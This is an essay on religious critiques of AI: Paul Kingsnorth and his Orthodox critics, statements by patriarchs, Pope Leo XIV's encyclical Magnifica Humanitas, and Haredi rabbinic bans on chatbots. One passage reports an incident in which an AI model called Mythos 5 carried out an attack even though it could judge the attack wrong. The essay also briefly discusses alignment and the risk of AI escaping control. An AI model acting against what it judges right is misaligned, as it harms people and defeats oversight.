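Kingsnorth's third testable claim is that AI developers are afraid of what they are making. In the 2026 campaign essay he cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who compared future AI to a "country of geniuses" that a national security adviser would regard as perhaps the gravest threat ever. Kingsnorth is right that Amodei is warning about something his own company is building. But Kingsnorth says these systems will not be especially motivated to obey people, while Amodei, in the passage quoted, allows for anything from complete obedience to alien motives.

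The 2023 essay treats the same subject less carefully. Kingsnorth writes that over half of those developing AI saw at least a 10% chance that it would lead to human extinction. He took this from a talk by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, who were citing a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The survey questioned people who had published at two machine-learning conferences, and many of them did not work for AI companies. Only 162 people answered the relevant question, so half of them is about 81 researchers.

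Other technical claims in the essay were wrong at the time. Kingsnorth said that billions of people were using AI chatbots every day, but ChatGPT, the most popular, had 100 million weekly users in 2023, according to Tech.eu (October 2025). OpenAI reported a total of 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), which is much closer to his figure.

He also wrote that AI systems trained in English had "secretly taught themselves" Persian. The models did not learn it in secret, because the internet text they learn from includes a great deal of Persian. A model that has learned from text in many languages can often apply a skill learned in one language to another, even if its later training was in English. This surprised some developers.

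The essay's most misleading claim concerns "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others believe or want, which Kingsnorth calls a key indicator of consciousness. Some psychologists had given chatbots tests of this ability designed for children. In one, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and the model has to predict what someone who has only read the label will think is inside. The Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman changed the story so that the bag was transparent, and the model still answered "chocolate". Later models do better on such tests, but even a perfect score would show only that a system can predict beliefs, not that it feels anything. Kingsnorth also says that Sydney convinced Roose he was unhappy with his wife, but Roose had told the chatbot that he was happily married.

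In 2023, Kingsnorth wrote that AI systems could improve themselves and each other independently. They could not do this to any great extent then, but METR's review of automated research at Anthropic suggests that this had begun to change by 2026. He also suggested that AI might be "more advanced than us" by 2024, which was premature but less absurd than most readers would have thought.

None of these tests could detect a spirit. Kingsnorth observes a vast, growing system that draws on people's desires and that nobody seems to control. Blix and Glimmer observe the same things but blame competition, which they call a "will without a willer", whereas Kingsnorth thinks there is a willer. Both explanations predict the same phones, data centres and frightened executives, so evidence about those things cannot show which is right.

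A Christian might reply that believers can judge a spirit by its fruits, such as pride, despair or love. But a phone can make its owner vain and miserable whether a demon or an advertising department is behind it. People who already believe in demons may reasonably find the demonic explanation plausible, but the phone's effects give nobody else a reason to accept it.

### Criticism from fellow Christians

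Joel Miller, an American writer who is also Orthodox, rejects Kingsnorth's account of history. In *Against Paul Kingsnorth's 'Against the Machine'*, published in Miller's Book Review, he argues that capitalism, individualism and secular government grew out of Christianity. Medieval monks, for instance, developed credit and investment to manage what their estates produced. Miller sees these institutions as practical answers to real problems and credits them with longer lives, wider literacy and less poverty. He therefore concludes that there is no malign Machine, and that people made this culture and can improve it.

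Kingsnorth replied in the comments that his book already traces the modern West to Christianity and admits the gains were real. But he thinks capitalism began when landowners seized common land, and that it could spread only after Christians stopped treating usury as a sin. He added that the real disagreement was about theology, because the Machine is "the spirit of the serpent in the garden", who tempted Adam and Eve to become like gods.

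History alone can't settle this argument, because an institution's origins, whether in a monastery or in theft, don't determine whether it does good or harm. Kingsnorth's reply also makes his position harder to test, since life expectancy figures can't be evidence against a claim about the serpent.

Miller also objects, more convincingly, that the life Kingsnorth recommends, with home schooling, smallholdings and communities of shared belief, is legal because liberal states protect people who want to live differently. Kingsnorth answers that hill peoples in Southeast Asia lived this way without any liberal state. But they did it by staying out of reach of governments, which is harder now, and Kingsnorth lives in a country whose constitution protects parents who teach their children at home.

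In *Against the Machine?* (2025), a reviewer for the conservative Catholic *Crisis Magazine* questions whether the book's view of human nature is Christian. According to the review, Kingsnorth calls the Machine "a tendency within us" and finds it already at work in ancient Egypt. The reviewer asks how anyone can hope to live free of it if that is true. The reviewer also thinks Kingsnorth is suspicious of all civilised life, even the cafés and chocolate shops of a small tourist town, and argues that Christians should believe that God is at work in any society and that people can learn to use technology well.

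Kingsnorth's essay contains an answer to the first objection. Christians have long believed that everyone has a tendency to sin, and they practise ascesis for that reason, without expecting to be rid of it in this life. The reviewer complains that the book says too little about this inner struggle and too much about waste and consumerism. Kingsnorth himself says the book's best practical advice is to "raindance on the astroturf", which gives a family little guidance.

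The same reviewer suspects that AI is demonic, but this does not lead the reviewer to Kingsnorth's despair of the West or his wish to start again outside it. Believing that AI is demonic therefore does not settle how to respond to it.

The breadth of the idea troubles other readers more than its theology does. In The New Atlantis' *The Cassandra of ‘The Machine’*, Charles Carman lists things that Kingsnorth identifies with the Machine or counts among its causes, including ambition, the city, capitalism, liberal culture and the philosophy of Thomas Aquinas. Carman finds such claims "too vague to call either correct or incorrect". He also notes that Kingsnorth condemns reason as part of the Machine but borrows heavily from Iain McGilchrist, a psychiatrist who insists that civilisation needs reason.

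Carman still thinks the warning may be right. He compares it to a slow poisoning in an Agatha Christie story, where the victim's complaint sounds imaginary until she dies. If something is destroying people gradually, they may have to act before they are sure what it is. This is a fair reason to investigate, but it would support any vague alarm equally well. Even Christie's victim could name a suspect and a symptom, and she felt better when the suspect was away. Kingsnorth could offer similar evidence by saying which technologies do the damage and whether people recover when they stop using them.

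### What councils and patriarchs have said

No one person can speak for the whole Eastern Orthodox Church on AI, because it is a family of self-governing churches. The Ecumenical Patriarch, Bartholomew of Constantinople, has a place of honour among its leaders but cannot command the others.

The closest thing to a common Orthodox position on technology comes from the Holy and Great Council (2016), held in Crete. In its encyclical, the council welcomed the benefits of technology, such as cures for serious diseases, but warned that it could also manipulate human freedom and turn a person into "a mechanical device of controlled thought". The council did not ask for control over research, and said in a shorter message that the church "avoids placing scientific investigation under tutelage". But four of the fourteen Orthodox churches, those of Russia, Bulgaria, Georgia and Antioch, did not take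 part.

Kingsnorth could find support for his remedy in the encyclical, where the bishops wrote that self-restraint is for all Christians, not only monks. But they distinguished this from any asceticism that cuts people off "from life" and from one another. Kingsnorth's stricter asceticism avoids this only because he tells people to leave the internet together.

Bartholomew later commissioned a group of experts to write a fuller statement of social teaching, *For the Life of the World* (2020). It mentions "new algorithms for artificial intelligence" once, as a development the church must watch. It tells Christians to rejoice in scientific progress and priests to use the internet and social media. But it also expects instant global communication to do at least as much harm as good, and in unforeseen ways more. It differs from Kingsnorth less in its view of the dangers than in its position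 that Christians should stay engaged with the technology and use it well.

Bartholomew's own language can be just as dark. In Athens in May 2025 he spoke of an "impending robotocracy" (Gatopoulos and Giannakouris, 2025, *Orthodox Church leader says faith is humanity's safeguard against the 'impending robotocracy'*). But he does not oppose technological progress. Orthodox Times' *Ecumenical Patriarch Bartholomew on AI* (2026) quotes him in January 2025 on both AI's "immense potential" in health care, education and environmental protection and its risks to privacy, equality and institutions. That September he said that no prudent person could deny the benefits of science, but that science could not overcome injustice, fanaticism or death, and in May 2026 he said that "life is not digital."

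Other patriarchs warn gravely about the technology but permit its use. Ilia II of Georgia told a conference in Thessaloniki that AI could drive the world "into an abyss" and make it a victim of sins never seen before, according to *Georgian Patriarch*, a report by the Orthodox news agency UOJ. In the same address he said that the church should use modern technology to strengthen Christian values. His warning may sound like Kingsnorth's, but Kingsnorth would not expect technology to help.

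Patriarch Daniel of Bulgaria, speaking in Thessaloniki in September 2025, was most concerned about worship. UOJ's *Patriarch of Bulgaria* (2025) quotes his warning that AI must not create the illusion that it can replace prayer and ascetic struggle. He argued that however far AI develops, it will never have "the mind of Christ", which people receive as a gift through prayer and the sacraments. On this view, a machine that wrote a flawless prayer would still not have prayed. The argument does not depend on any limit to AI's intelligence, so advances in AI could not disprove it.

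In June 2026, Orthodox and Catholic bishops met in Toronto to discuss Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. According to OrthoChristian's *Orthodox and Catholic bishops say AI cannot replace human relationships* (2026), they warned against the concentration of technological power in a few corporations and insisted that people must remain accountable for decisions made with AI. One of the two Orthodox bishops who took part, Ioan Casian, belongs to the Romanian Church, which Kingsnorth joined.

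### Apocalyptic voices online

Ordinary believers may find something quite different online. In *Contemporary Orthodox Views of Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence in Online Resources*, Nicolaidis and Costache (2026) looked at what an Orthodox Christian without theological training would find on the internet in English, Greek and Romanian. They compared independent articles and videos with church documents, bishops' statements and conference reports.

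Nicolaidis and Costache found the most alarming claims among independent writers. One Romanian writer called AI satanic and linked it to 5G networks, brain implants and cryptocurrency. A news site reported that a priest had tried to make ChatGPT declare Orthodoxy the only true church, then concluded, for no clear reason, that AI might be the Beast of the Apocalypse. When the Archdiocese of Athens helped organise a conference on using AI to diagnose and support people with autism, a critic accused the archbishop of preparing to surrender to the "New Age". Nicolaidis and Costache say such writers confuse a technology with its misuse and spread panic.

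Most official statements and expert conferences were calmer. Speakers encouraged research, warned about addiction and isolation, and asked for ethical limits. Some theologians were more open to AI. Marius Dorobantu, who studies AI and theology, proposed that Orthodox Christians should understand the image of God as a task or calling, so that they could see even a very capable AI as an ally.

Some church representatives, like the amateur critics, have taken radical positions on technology. In 2019 Georgios Lekkas, who represented the Church of Greece at the European Union, wanted governments to treat research that merges people with machines as a crime against humanity. He also wanted laws against AI that people cannot distinguish from a human. In 2021 a representative of the Russian Church said that all human development must include a religious dimension. Nicolaidis and Costache report these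 cases fairly but treat them as departures from the mainstream.

The survey covers only material from before 2024, so it cannot show how Orthodox Christians responded to the much more capable systems of 2025 and 2026. Kingsnorth's essay appeared before 2024, but Nicolaidis and Costache do not discuss it, and his book and most of the patriarchs' statements came later. They also did not count the articles or measure how many people read them. They say that conspiracy theories spread in direct proportion to churches' neglect of scientific education, but they offer no measurements of either. They are not neutral observers, since both have worked to bring Orthodoxy and science together, and Costache is a priest in the Romanian Church.

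Kingsnorth does not fit easily on either side of this contrast. Like the apocalyptic writers, he talks of Antichrist, but he does not accuse a secret group of plotting against the church, and he draws on what developers say in public. His belief in demons is ordinary Orthodox teaching. At baptism, the priest commands the devil to depart, and the candidate or a godparent renounces him. But the churches do not teach, as Kingsnorth suggests, that a demon is using computers to build itself a body.

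### Whether moderation works

The practical dispute between Kingsnorth and the bishops is whether people can use these technologies without being ruled by them. Patriarch Daniel thinks believers can set limits if they take part in the life of the church. Kingsnorth found monks using smartphones on Mount Athos, the centre of Orthodox monasticism in Greece, and asked who could resist if the monks could not.

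Some bishops also have doubts about technology. Ignatie of Huși, a Romanian Orthodox bishop, recommends "digital fasting" during Lent, a milder form of ascesis similar to Kingsnorth's. In 2021 he called technology a blessing that people must use well. Two years later, Nicolaidis and Costache report, he said, "We become the tools of our own tools," and admitted that he was addicted to social media himself.

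In 2018, economists in the United States tested something close to a digital fast by paying Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The users became slightly happier, and several weeks after the payments ended they were still spending about a fifth less time on Facebook's mobile app than people who had not taken the break. This supports Bishop Ignatie's advice, though most of the users returned to Facebook. Nobody knows whether a month without an AI companion, which remembers its user and answers with apparent affection, would reduce later use as much.

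## The Catholic critique in Pope Leo XIV's encyclical Magnifica Humanitas

Kingsnorth and the Orthodox bishops mostly tell believers how to live with technology, while Pope Leo XIV also tells governments and companies how to build it. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), came out on 25 May 2026. An encyclical is a letter from a pope, traditionally to the bishops and the wider Catholic world, and is one of the Church's most authoritative forms of teaching, according to the Australian Catholic University's article *Pope Leo warns of AI’s risks to humanity in his first encyclical* (2026). Leo claims moral rather than scientific authority for the letter, and warns in paragraph 98 that any statement about AI may soon be out of date.

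The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) was signed on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum* ("Of New Things"). In that earlier encyclical, Pope Leo XIII responded to the Industrial Revolution by defending both private property and the dignity of workers, and so began the tradition of Catholic social teaching. When some objected that the Church should keep to the message of eternal life, he replied that it could not preach the Gospel and overlook how people lived. Leo XIV took his name in Leo XIII's honour. Umphrey (2026), in *The Rival Theologies of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that Leo XIV spoke of AI as a challenge for the Church two days after his election.

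### Babel, Jerusalem and the technocratic paradigm

Leo organizes the letter around two building projects from the Bible (paragraphs 7–10). In the Genesis story of Babel, people who share one language start a tower that will reach heaven and make them famous, and God stops them by confusing their speech. In the Book of Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court returns to ruined Jerusalem, where families and tradesmen each repair a stretch of the wall. Leo uses Babel to represent technology that serves power and makes everyone alike, and Jerusalem to represent technology that different people build together for the common good.

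The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who goes through the encyclical paragraph by paragraph in *RTMH*, complains that this is not what happens in Genesis, where God seems to object to how much people can achieve together. He later accepted a suggestion that Leo had in mind Saint Augustine, who divided humanity into a city that loves itself and a city that loves God. But he still wonders which way of building works better. The stories are about what is worth building, not which way works better, and a project that consults everyone may never get finished.

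Leo calls the modern version of Babel the "technocratic paradigm", a term from his predecessor, Pope Francis. He means the habit of letting efficiency, control and profit alone decide personal, social and economic questions (92). Leo does not object to efficiency itself. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI that two Vatican departments published under Francis, gives the example of using AI to decide who receives medical treatment based mainly on economic measures. A program that ranked patients by the cost of each extra year of life would put many old and disabled people near the bottom, even if it worked perfectly.

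This sounds like Ellul's idea of technique, in which the most efficient method displaces the others without anyone really choosing it, but Leo describes a habit that people and governments can break.

Leo thinks they will find it harder to break because private companies now control much of the technology, and the public can't see or challenge their decisions (95). His answer draws on an old Catholic teaching that God meant the goods of the earth for everyone. People may own property, but they must use it for the common good, and Leo now counts patents, algorithms, digital platforms and data among these goods. This would limit how AI companies use their property without abolishing private ownership. A reader can accept this argument without accepting Marx's theory of surplus value.

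### Who decides what a moral machine does

Leo denies that any technology is morally neutral (104), because designers make moral choices when they decide what a system will measure, reward and ignore. Ellul also denied it, but his reason was that a technology's good and bad uses are inseparable. Leo thinks designers could choose better, so he can hold them responsible. He wants someone to answer for every decision an AI system makes, and wants the people affected by a decision to be able to contest it (105).

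Mowshowitz objects that this rule amounts to a ban, because nobody can make the decisions of an AI or a human mind fully transparent. That would follow if accountability meant tracing every calculation, but a court can hold a hospital responsible for a surgeon's mistake without examining the surgeon's brain. Similarly, if a bank uses AI to decide on loans, a law could require the bank to give reasons for a refusal, let a person review the decision and pay for any errors.

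Mowshowitz has a better case against Leo's claim that algorithms leave no room for mercy when they select who is "worthy" (103). Any fixed rule has this fault, and fixed rules often protect people who have no connections. Mowshowitz gives the example of American universities that stopped using the SAT, a standard admissions test, in the name of equality. He argues that poor applicants win more places when universities use the test than when staff judge the whole application. An official who can show mercy can also show favouritism, so we would have to compare the results of both methods before assuming that people are kinder.

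Leo's most distinctive argument is about alignment (107). Yudkowsky and Soares fear that nobody knows how to give a machine good values. Leo argues that even if someone did, a few companies would choose those values for everybody else. He writes that a more moral AI is "not enough if that morality is determined by a ...". He wants the public to discuss the ethical frameworks behind AI openly, and wants politics to be able to slow development. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, praises this passage for recognising the danger of concentrated power. Mowshowitz thinks that slowing development so that "communities" can take part would mostly obstruct useful technology.

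The passage creates a difficulty for Leo. He holds that abortion and euthanasia are gravely wrong whatever voters think. If the public in a largely secular country decided how a chatbot should discuss these subjects, the result might be further from Catholic teaching than a company's choice. Leo asks for "shared standards of social justice", but people would first have to agree on them.

Leo writes in paragraph 110 that AI "needs to be disarmed", and he means this to apply outside war as well. Just Tech, a publication of the Social Science Research Council, interprets this as giving up the mentality of domination in the pursuit of commercial or geopolitical power. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) quotes Leo's condemnation of the "race for ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets". When he presented the letter, he compared AI to nuclear energy, which he said must serve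 everyone.

Levin, in *Pope Leo’s First AI Encyclical*, reads this as direct support for international efforts to make AGI safe. It does support government restraint of the race. But nuclear treaties rely on counting warheads and inspecting particular sites, and Leo does not identify anything similar for AI companies to limit.

### Whether AI understands

Leo accepts that nobody fully understands how AI works, including its developers. He writes in paragraph 98 that developers have "cultivated" current systems more than built them, much as Yudkowsky and Soares call them "grown". He concludes that people need more scientific research and more moral reflection.

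Leo is far more confident in paragraph 99, where he writes that AI systems only imitate some functions of human intelligence. He says they have no body, do not feel joy or pain, have no moral conscience and "do not understand what they produce", and he describes machine learning as "a form of statistical adaptation". Haggstrom sees some tension, though perhaps not a full contradiction, between the two paragraphs, because it is hard to be sure what does not happen inside these systems if their inner workings are unknown.

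The Vatican's 2025 note, *Antiqua et Nova*, provides the reasoning that Leo leaves out. *Antiqua et Nova* treats intelligence as a capacity of the whole person. Following the medieval philosopher Thomas Aquinas, it divides intelligence into reason, which works through an argument step by step, and intellect, which grasps a truth directly. It also holds that body and soul form a single nature, so a person normally comes to know things through the body. AI has neither a human body nor a soul, so according to the note it can perform tasks but cannot think, and neither a better model nor a robot body would change that.

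The argument is consistent, but it depends on the belief that people have souls. Haggstrom argues that the phrase about statistics proves little by itself, because the brain is also made of simple parts, atoms, and still produces intelligence. Leo can answer this objection because he believes a person is more than atoms, but someone who thinks the brain is all there is to the mind has no good answer. Haggstrom thinks Leo is wrong but calls his worldview coherent.

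Whether the AI systems of 2026 refute paragraph 99's claim that AI lacks understanding depends on what "understand" means. If it means using ideas correctly in new situations, these systems understand a good deal of mathematics. When Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, there was no earlier proof for the model to imitate. But Leo bases his claim on AI's lack of the "affective, relational and spiritual perspective" in which people grow wise. No proof could show that a machine has that perspective, and by the same reasoning, lacking it does not prevent a machine from doing anything a mathematician can do.

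The UK AI Security Institute's July incident is a test of Leo's claim about conscience. When researchers asked Mythos 5 about its attack, it usually gave the right answer, so in that sense it could judge good and evil. But this judgement did not stop it from attacking. That failure is closer to what Leo means, though people also do things they know to be wrong.

His claim about feelings is harder to test. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, leads a team that studies what happens inside AI models. At the encyclical's launch, he said his team had found evidence of introspection and internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", but that he did not know what this meant (Olah, 2026, *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*). A state that functionally mirrors fear affects a model's behaviour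 somewhat as fear affects a person's, but the model may feel nothing. The findings are a reason to keep investigating a question that Leo treats as settled, though they do not refute him.

### Human dignity and human limits

Leo grounds human dignity in the image of God, which makes human worth infinite, equal and unearned, whatever a person can or cannot do. His defense of dignity therefore does not depend on paragraph 99. On this view, God gives worth to everyone, so a person with advanced dementia has as much of it as a mathematician, and a machine that surpasses the mathematician reduces neither person's worth. Every improvement in AI would reduce human worth if it depended instead on reasoning better than anything else on Earth. Leo thus has the account of human nature that Harper found missing in secular critics.

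The Vatican's 2025 note is compatible with this defence, even though it calls intelligence an essential part of the image of God. It gives "rational" a very wide meaning that includes loving, choosing and the life of the body, so a machine would not share in the image merely by reasoning better than people. The note also places the image in people's relationships and in their task of caring for the earth, and so combines all three views that Herzfeld distinguishes.

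Paragraph 99 matters more for how people should treat machines. Mowshowitz objects that after 96 paragraphs about the worth of the weakest, Leo excludes AI from moral concern almost without argument. If a machine could suffer, the doctrine that humans are made in God's image would not by itself justify cruelty to it. Catholic teaching condemns making animals suffer needlessly, even though they do not bear God's image either.

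Leo applies his view of dignity to transhumanism and to posthumanism, which he describes as joining humans with machines (115–116). He fears that if society treats human beings as something to improve and surpass, it will regard some as better than others (117). He also thinks people increasingly see illness, old age and dependence as defects to correct. He writes that relieving suffering is wise, but that people often flourish through their limits, which can teach them compassion and wisdom and open them to God (118–120).

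Leo's account of dignity implies that an enhanced person could not be worth more than anyone else, so his fear must be about how people would treat one another. That fear has some basis, since employers who could hire workers with enhanced memories might refuse to hire anyone else. But expensive schooling raises the same fear, and the usual remedy is to give more people access to such schooling.

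Leo also leaves unclear where healing ends and enhancement begins. A drug that slowed ageing might prevent more dementia than any treatment for dementia itself. It would serve a goal he approves of, relieving suffering, by removing a limit he thinks people should accept.

Mowshowitz finds it ironic that a pope who promises eternal life praises finitude. Leo thinks people can become "more than human", but only through God, and he calls this a "radical departure from Promethean dreams". Transhumanists want to achieve through engineering something that Christians hope to receive as a gift from God. This difference does not give people who expect no such gift a reason to reject the engineering.

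### Work and weapons

In the fourth chapter, Leo argues that work gives people dignity and a place among others, so government payments can help in an emergency but cannot replace a job. He welcomes the automation of menial tasks and does not want to preserve every existing job, but he wants governments to act before jobs disappear. He asks companies to prioritize creating and protecting jobs, and governments to support retraining, change their tax systems and steer investment towards the poor.

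Mowshowitz thinks this would be ruinous, and that governments should let companies automate and share out the gains. Suppose a person does a job for £30,000 a year and an AI system can do it for £10,000. A government could let the employer automate, tax away the £20,000 saved and give it to the worker, leaving the employer no worse off. If the worker could earn more than £10,000 elsewhere, he would be better off. Leo worries about the worker who finds no other job, who would lose a third of his income and, in Leo's view, something that no payment could make up for.

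Haggstrom agrees with Leo about the need for caution but objects that Leo's chapter does not weigh the harm of automation against the prosperity it has brought over the past two centuries. He also objects that Leo takes for granted that society should organise itself around paid work, even if machines could free people from it. Transformer argues that retraining may help when an industry closes, but not if AI takes over most of the jobs that people could retrain for. The job studies of 2026 have not found losses on that scale, so Leo's measures suit today's labour market better than the one AI companies hope to create.

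Leo also condemns the conditions in which many of the people AI depends on work, and links those conditions to modern slavery and human trafficking. In the same chapter, he apologises for how long the Church took to condemn slavery. The apology makes his claim to moral authority more believable, but it also shows that the Church can be wrong about human dignity for centuries.

Leo sets his firmest rule in the fifth chapter, on war, where he forbids leaving "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. He requires that a particular person be responsible for each decision that could kill, and that investigators be able to reconstruct how it was made. He also calls for an international agreement to curb the arms race in military technology.

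However, a human decision can become a formality. If a system proposes 100 targets an hour to one officer, the officer has 36 seconds to consider each. An army could then technically obey Leo's rule while the system in effect chose the targets. The rule would protect people only if it also limited how fast the system could propose targets, and commanders would resist that limit for the reasons Hendrycks gives in his argument about armies. Leo anticipates this pressure and writes that speed and efficiency should never be the main reason for an irreversible decision in war.

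### How pessimistic Leo is

Leo thinks technology can do good or harm depending on what people choose. He calls AI a valuable tool and ends the letter with a call to hope. His general view of AI is techno-pessimist only in the weakest sense, since he thinks different rules and motives could make it serve people well.

Leo objects more strongly to two uses of AI, and better engineering would not resolve his objections. He opposes machines that decide whom to kill because he thinks a calculation cannot replace a moral judgement, even if the machine makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do. He also opposes the project of surpassing the human condition because he thinks people would lose something even if it succeeded safely.

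Kingsnorth is much more pessimistic than Leo. He expects the Machine to absorb attempts at reform, while Leo puts considerable trust in laws, schools and international organisations, and praises the founding of the United Nations. Mowshowitz and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, think Leo sounds like a European technocrat. That is a surprising criticism of someone who opposes the technocratic paradigm, but Leo isn't contradicting himself, because he objects to letting efficiency decide everything, not to regulation or expertise.

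### What Leo leaves out

Leo doesn't mention AGI or discuss whether a superintelligence might escape human control and kill everyone. He comes closest when he warns that autonomous weapons are becoming harder for people to control, and when he says that technology must not dominate humanity. He does discuss another catastrophic risk, warning that people have again begun to think of nuclear war as possible.

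Haggstrom traces the omission to paragraph 99. Someone who believes that AI has no real intelligence may assume that it could never threaten humanity's position. But the extinction argument does not require a machine to feel or understand anything in Leo's sense, just as Stockfish can win at chess without doing either. If Leo is right that AI has no conscience, he should worry more about a very capable system, because nothing inside it would make it hold back.

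The omission also affects his remedies. He relies on finding the person responsible for a decision, which can deter careless companies and compensate victims but is no use after an extinction. His calls for independent oversight, an end to the AI race and a political system able to slow development would help even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right. A Catholic who fears extinction can therefore use much of the encyclical, but would have to add extinction as the most urgent reason for acting on it.

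Leo could have addressed the subject without departing from Catholic teaching. *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's 2025 note on AI, mentions AGI, superintelligence and the fear that they could one day "eclipse the human person". Its section on war says that researchers' fears that AI weapons could threaten humanity's survival deserve serious attention. Transformer also notes that Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI, had called for sufficient oversight of any development of superintelligence, and it describes Leo's language as soft by comparison.

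Other Catholics think such critics expected the wrong document. Carlo Martinucci, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, replied that the encyclical is about Catholic social teaching in a time shaped by AI, not about AI itself. He thinks readers should not overlook paragraph 98, where Leo admits how little anyone understands these systems. A reader commenting on Transformer's article argued that warnings many people consider exaggerated might do more harm than good. Both replies help explain why Leo concentrated on familiar harms, but they are weaker as reasons for leaving out extinction altogether, since the 82-page encyclical also covers smartphones, school choice and the measurement of national income.

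### Olah at the Vatican and the industry's response

Leo was the first pope to present an encyclical in person, according to the National Catholic Reporter (2026), and Olah, an atheist, sat beside him. Fortune (2026) called Olah a "curious speaker" for the occasion, since he is a billionaire whose company builds the technology that worries the pope.

Olah began by admitting that every leading AI laboratory, including Anthropic, is subject to commercial and geopolitical pressures, as well as pride and ambition, that can conflict with doing the right thing. He therefore asked for informed critics outside the industry who would tell the laboratories when they were failing.

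He was also more specific than Leo about the danger that AI could displace human labour on a very large scale while a handful of wealthy countries develop it. He said that no mechanism exists for sharing the gains worldwide. The American government can tax an AI company in California to support American workers, but a clerk in Manila who loses her job to the company's model has no claim on that money, and her own government may be unable to tax the company.

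People disagreed about whether he should have been there. In the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Why is AI Company Anthropic Helping Launch Pope Leo XIV's Encyclical?*, the ethicist Brian Patrick Green calls him "probably the right person" to choose from the industry, and sees the invitation as a sign that the Church will talk to people with very different views. Umphrey asks whether the Vatican and Anthropic really agree or only present themselves as agreeing. They clearly disagree about paragraph 99, at least in how certain they are. Paragraph 107 is more awkward for Anthropic, because the company is one of the few that decide what morality an AI system learns.

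Claude may also have helped write the encyclical. Haggstrom reports that two analysts, Daniel Filan and a writer called Linch, concluded that AI had probably written large parts of it, and that Linch thought Claude was the most likely assistant. Style alone cannot show how much the pope's drafters checked or rewrote. Haggstrom often consults AI in his own writing, but he thinks it should not influence documents that may shape how humanity deals with AI, because its values could differ from ours.

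Others in the technology industry were less welcoming than Olah. Mowshowitz records that David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, warned against "handing governments sweeping power", and that Blake Scholl, who runs an aircraft company, criticised "clinging" to jobs. Sacks's warning has some force against Leo, who worries more about private power than about how governments might use the same technology. Leo does condemn mass surveillance and holds that the state should leave to families and local groups whatever they can do for themselves. But a government strong enough to break up AI monopolies and direct investment could also ignore those limits, and Leo does not explain what would stop it.

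## Jewish, Muslim and Buddhist critics

In early 2026, senior rabbis of the Gur Hasidic dynasty called AI "the evil inclination of our generation" and banned their followers from every form of "dialogue" with it, Israel National News reported. Gur is one of the largest groups of Haredim, Orthodox Jews who interpret Jewish law strictly and look to rabbis for guidance on most of life. The rabbis wrote only for their followers and were much stricter than Pope Leo XIV, who wrote for governments and companies as well as Catholics.

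### The Gur decree

Gur Hasidim may not converse with an AI system by phone, computer or any other means, even if their livelihood depends on it. They may not use AI customer service either. The rabbis allow tools that only produce an output, such as an image, as long as open-ended conversation is impossible and the community's supervisors approve.

The rabbis object that many people have found in AI "a new, available and convenient friend" and become addicted to talking to it. The rabbis consider this more dangerous than the unfiltered internet. In Jewish tradition, everyone has an evil inclination and can resist it, so the decree assumes that people can still avoid the harm, even though they cannot stop companies from building the technology.

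The exception for image tools will be hard to apply. A designer who asks for a picture and then a bluer sky is already having a kind of conversation, and programmers now instruct AI agents in ordinary sentences.

Earlier Haredi bans focused on what chatbots might tell people. JTA reported in 2023 that rabbis of the Skver Hasidim had banned AI tools, stressing the danger of "the open internet without any filter". That June, 25 prominent rabbis banned chatbots because they thought the answers were full of heresy, according to Sapir's *Jewish Technophobia*. The ban covered business use and, "even more so", Torah study, as translated in Israel365 News' *25 major rabbis rule it's forbidden to use AI*. A good enough filter would address the worry about heresy, but people could still befriend a chatbot.

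### Toil, the soul and the authority of rabbis

On 4 January 2026, leaders of four Hasidic dynasties and more than a dozen yeshivas, or schools for Torah study, met in Lakewood, New Jersey. They called for a day of prayer and fasting and agreed to promote phones that block AI, according to Lakewood Alerts' *Gedolei Yisroel Convene in Lakewood for Emergency Gathering to Address AI Dangers*. People can call or text some chatbots, so using a phone without a web browser no longer prevents access to AI.

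In *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?*, Keene describes the reasons for these decisions. One rabbi feared that people who get used to chatbots agreeing with them will find it harder to live with a spouse who disagrees. Others objected that AI lets people avoid *ameilut*, the toil of studying Torah, which the medieval commentator Rashi placed at the heart of religious life. A Haredi leader told Keene that a man preparing a short talk for his Sabbath table should open the book and find a question and an answer himself, because the process matters as well as the result.

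A better chatbot would make this problem worse, because people would be more tempted to use its talks. But the argument does not rule out every use of AI. A student who asks a chatbot to find six medieval comments on a verse still has to read them and work out why they disagree.

The same leader said that every Jew has a spark from God and that two Jews who study together connect their sparks. As with Patriarch Daniel's argument about prayer, no advance in AI could disprove this claim, but it will persuade only people who already believe in the spark.

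Binyamin Chuta, an Israeli rabbi who rules on Jewish law, is more worried about authority. He told Spiriton (2026), in *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend*, that AI presents every opinion on a question and lets people choose the easiest, a choice he never gives those who ask him. Even if AI made no mistakes, he said, it would be "a rabbi that gives permission for everything". A company could make a chatbot give one strict answer, but the company would then hold the authority that Chuta thinks belongs to a rabbi.

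### How far Haredim follow the bans

The bans bind only people who accept the authority of the rabbis behind them. Byron (2026) points out in *The Jewish Case Against AI* that traditionalist Orthodox Judaism has no central governing body and that other Haredi groups mocked the Lakewood meeting.

Many Haredim already use AI. In an informal 2025 survey by Ruth Tsuria of Seton Hall University, 94% of ultra-Orthodox respondents in the United States used AI at least once a week. Two thirds asked it questions about Jewish law, according to NEWSru.co.il's *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of a Times of Israel report. People who shun technology may have been less likely to take part, so the true share is probably lower.

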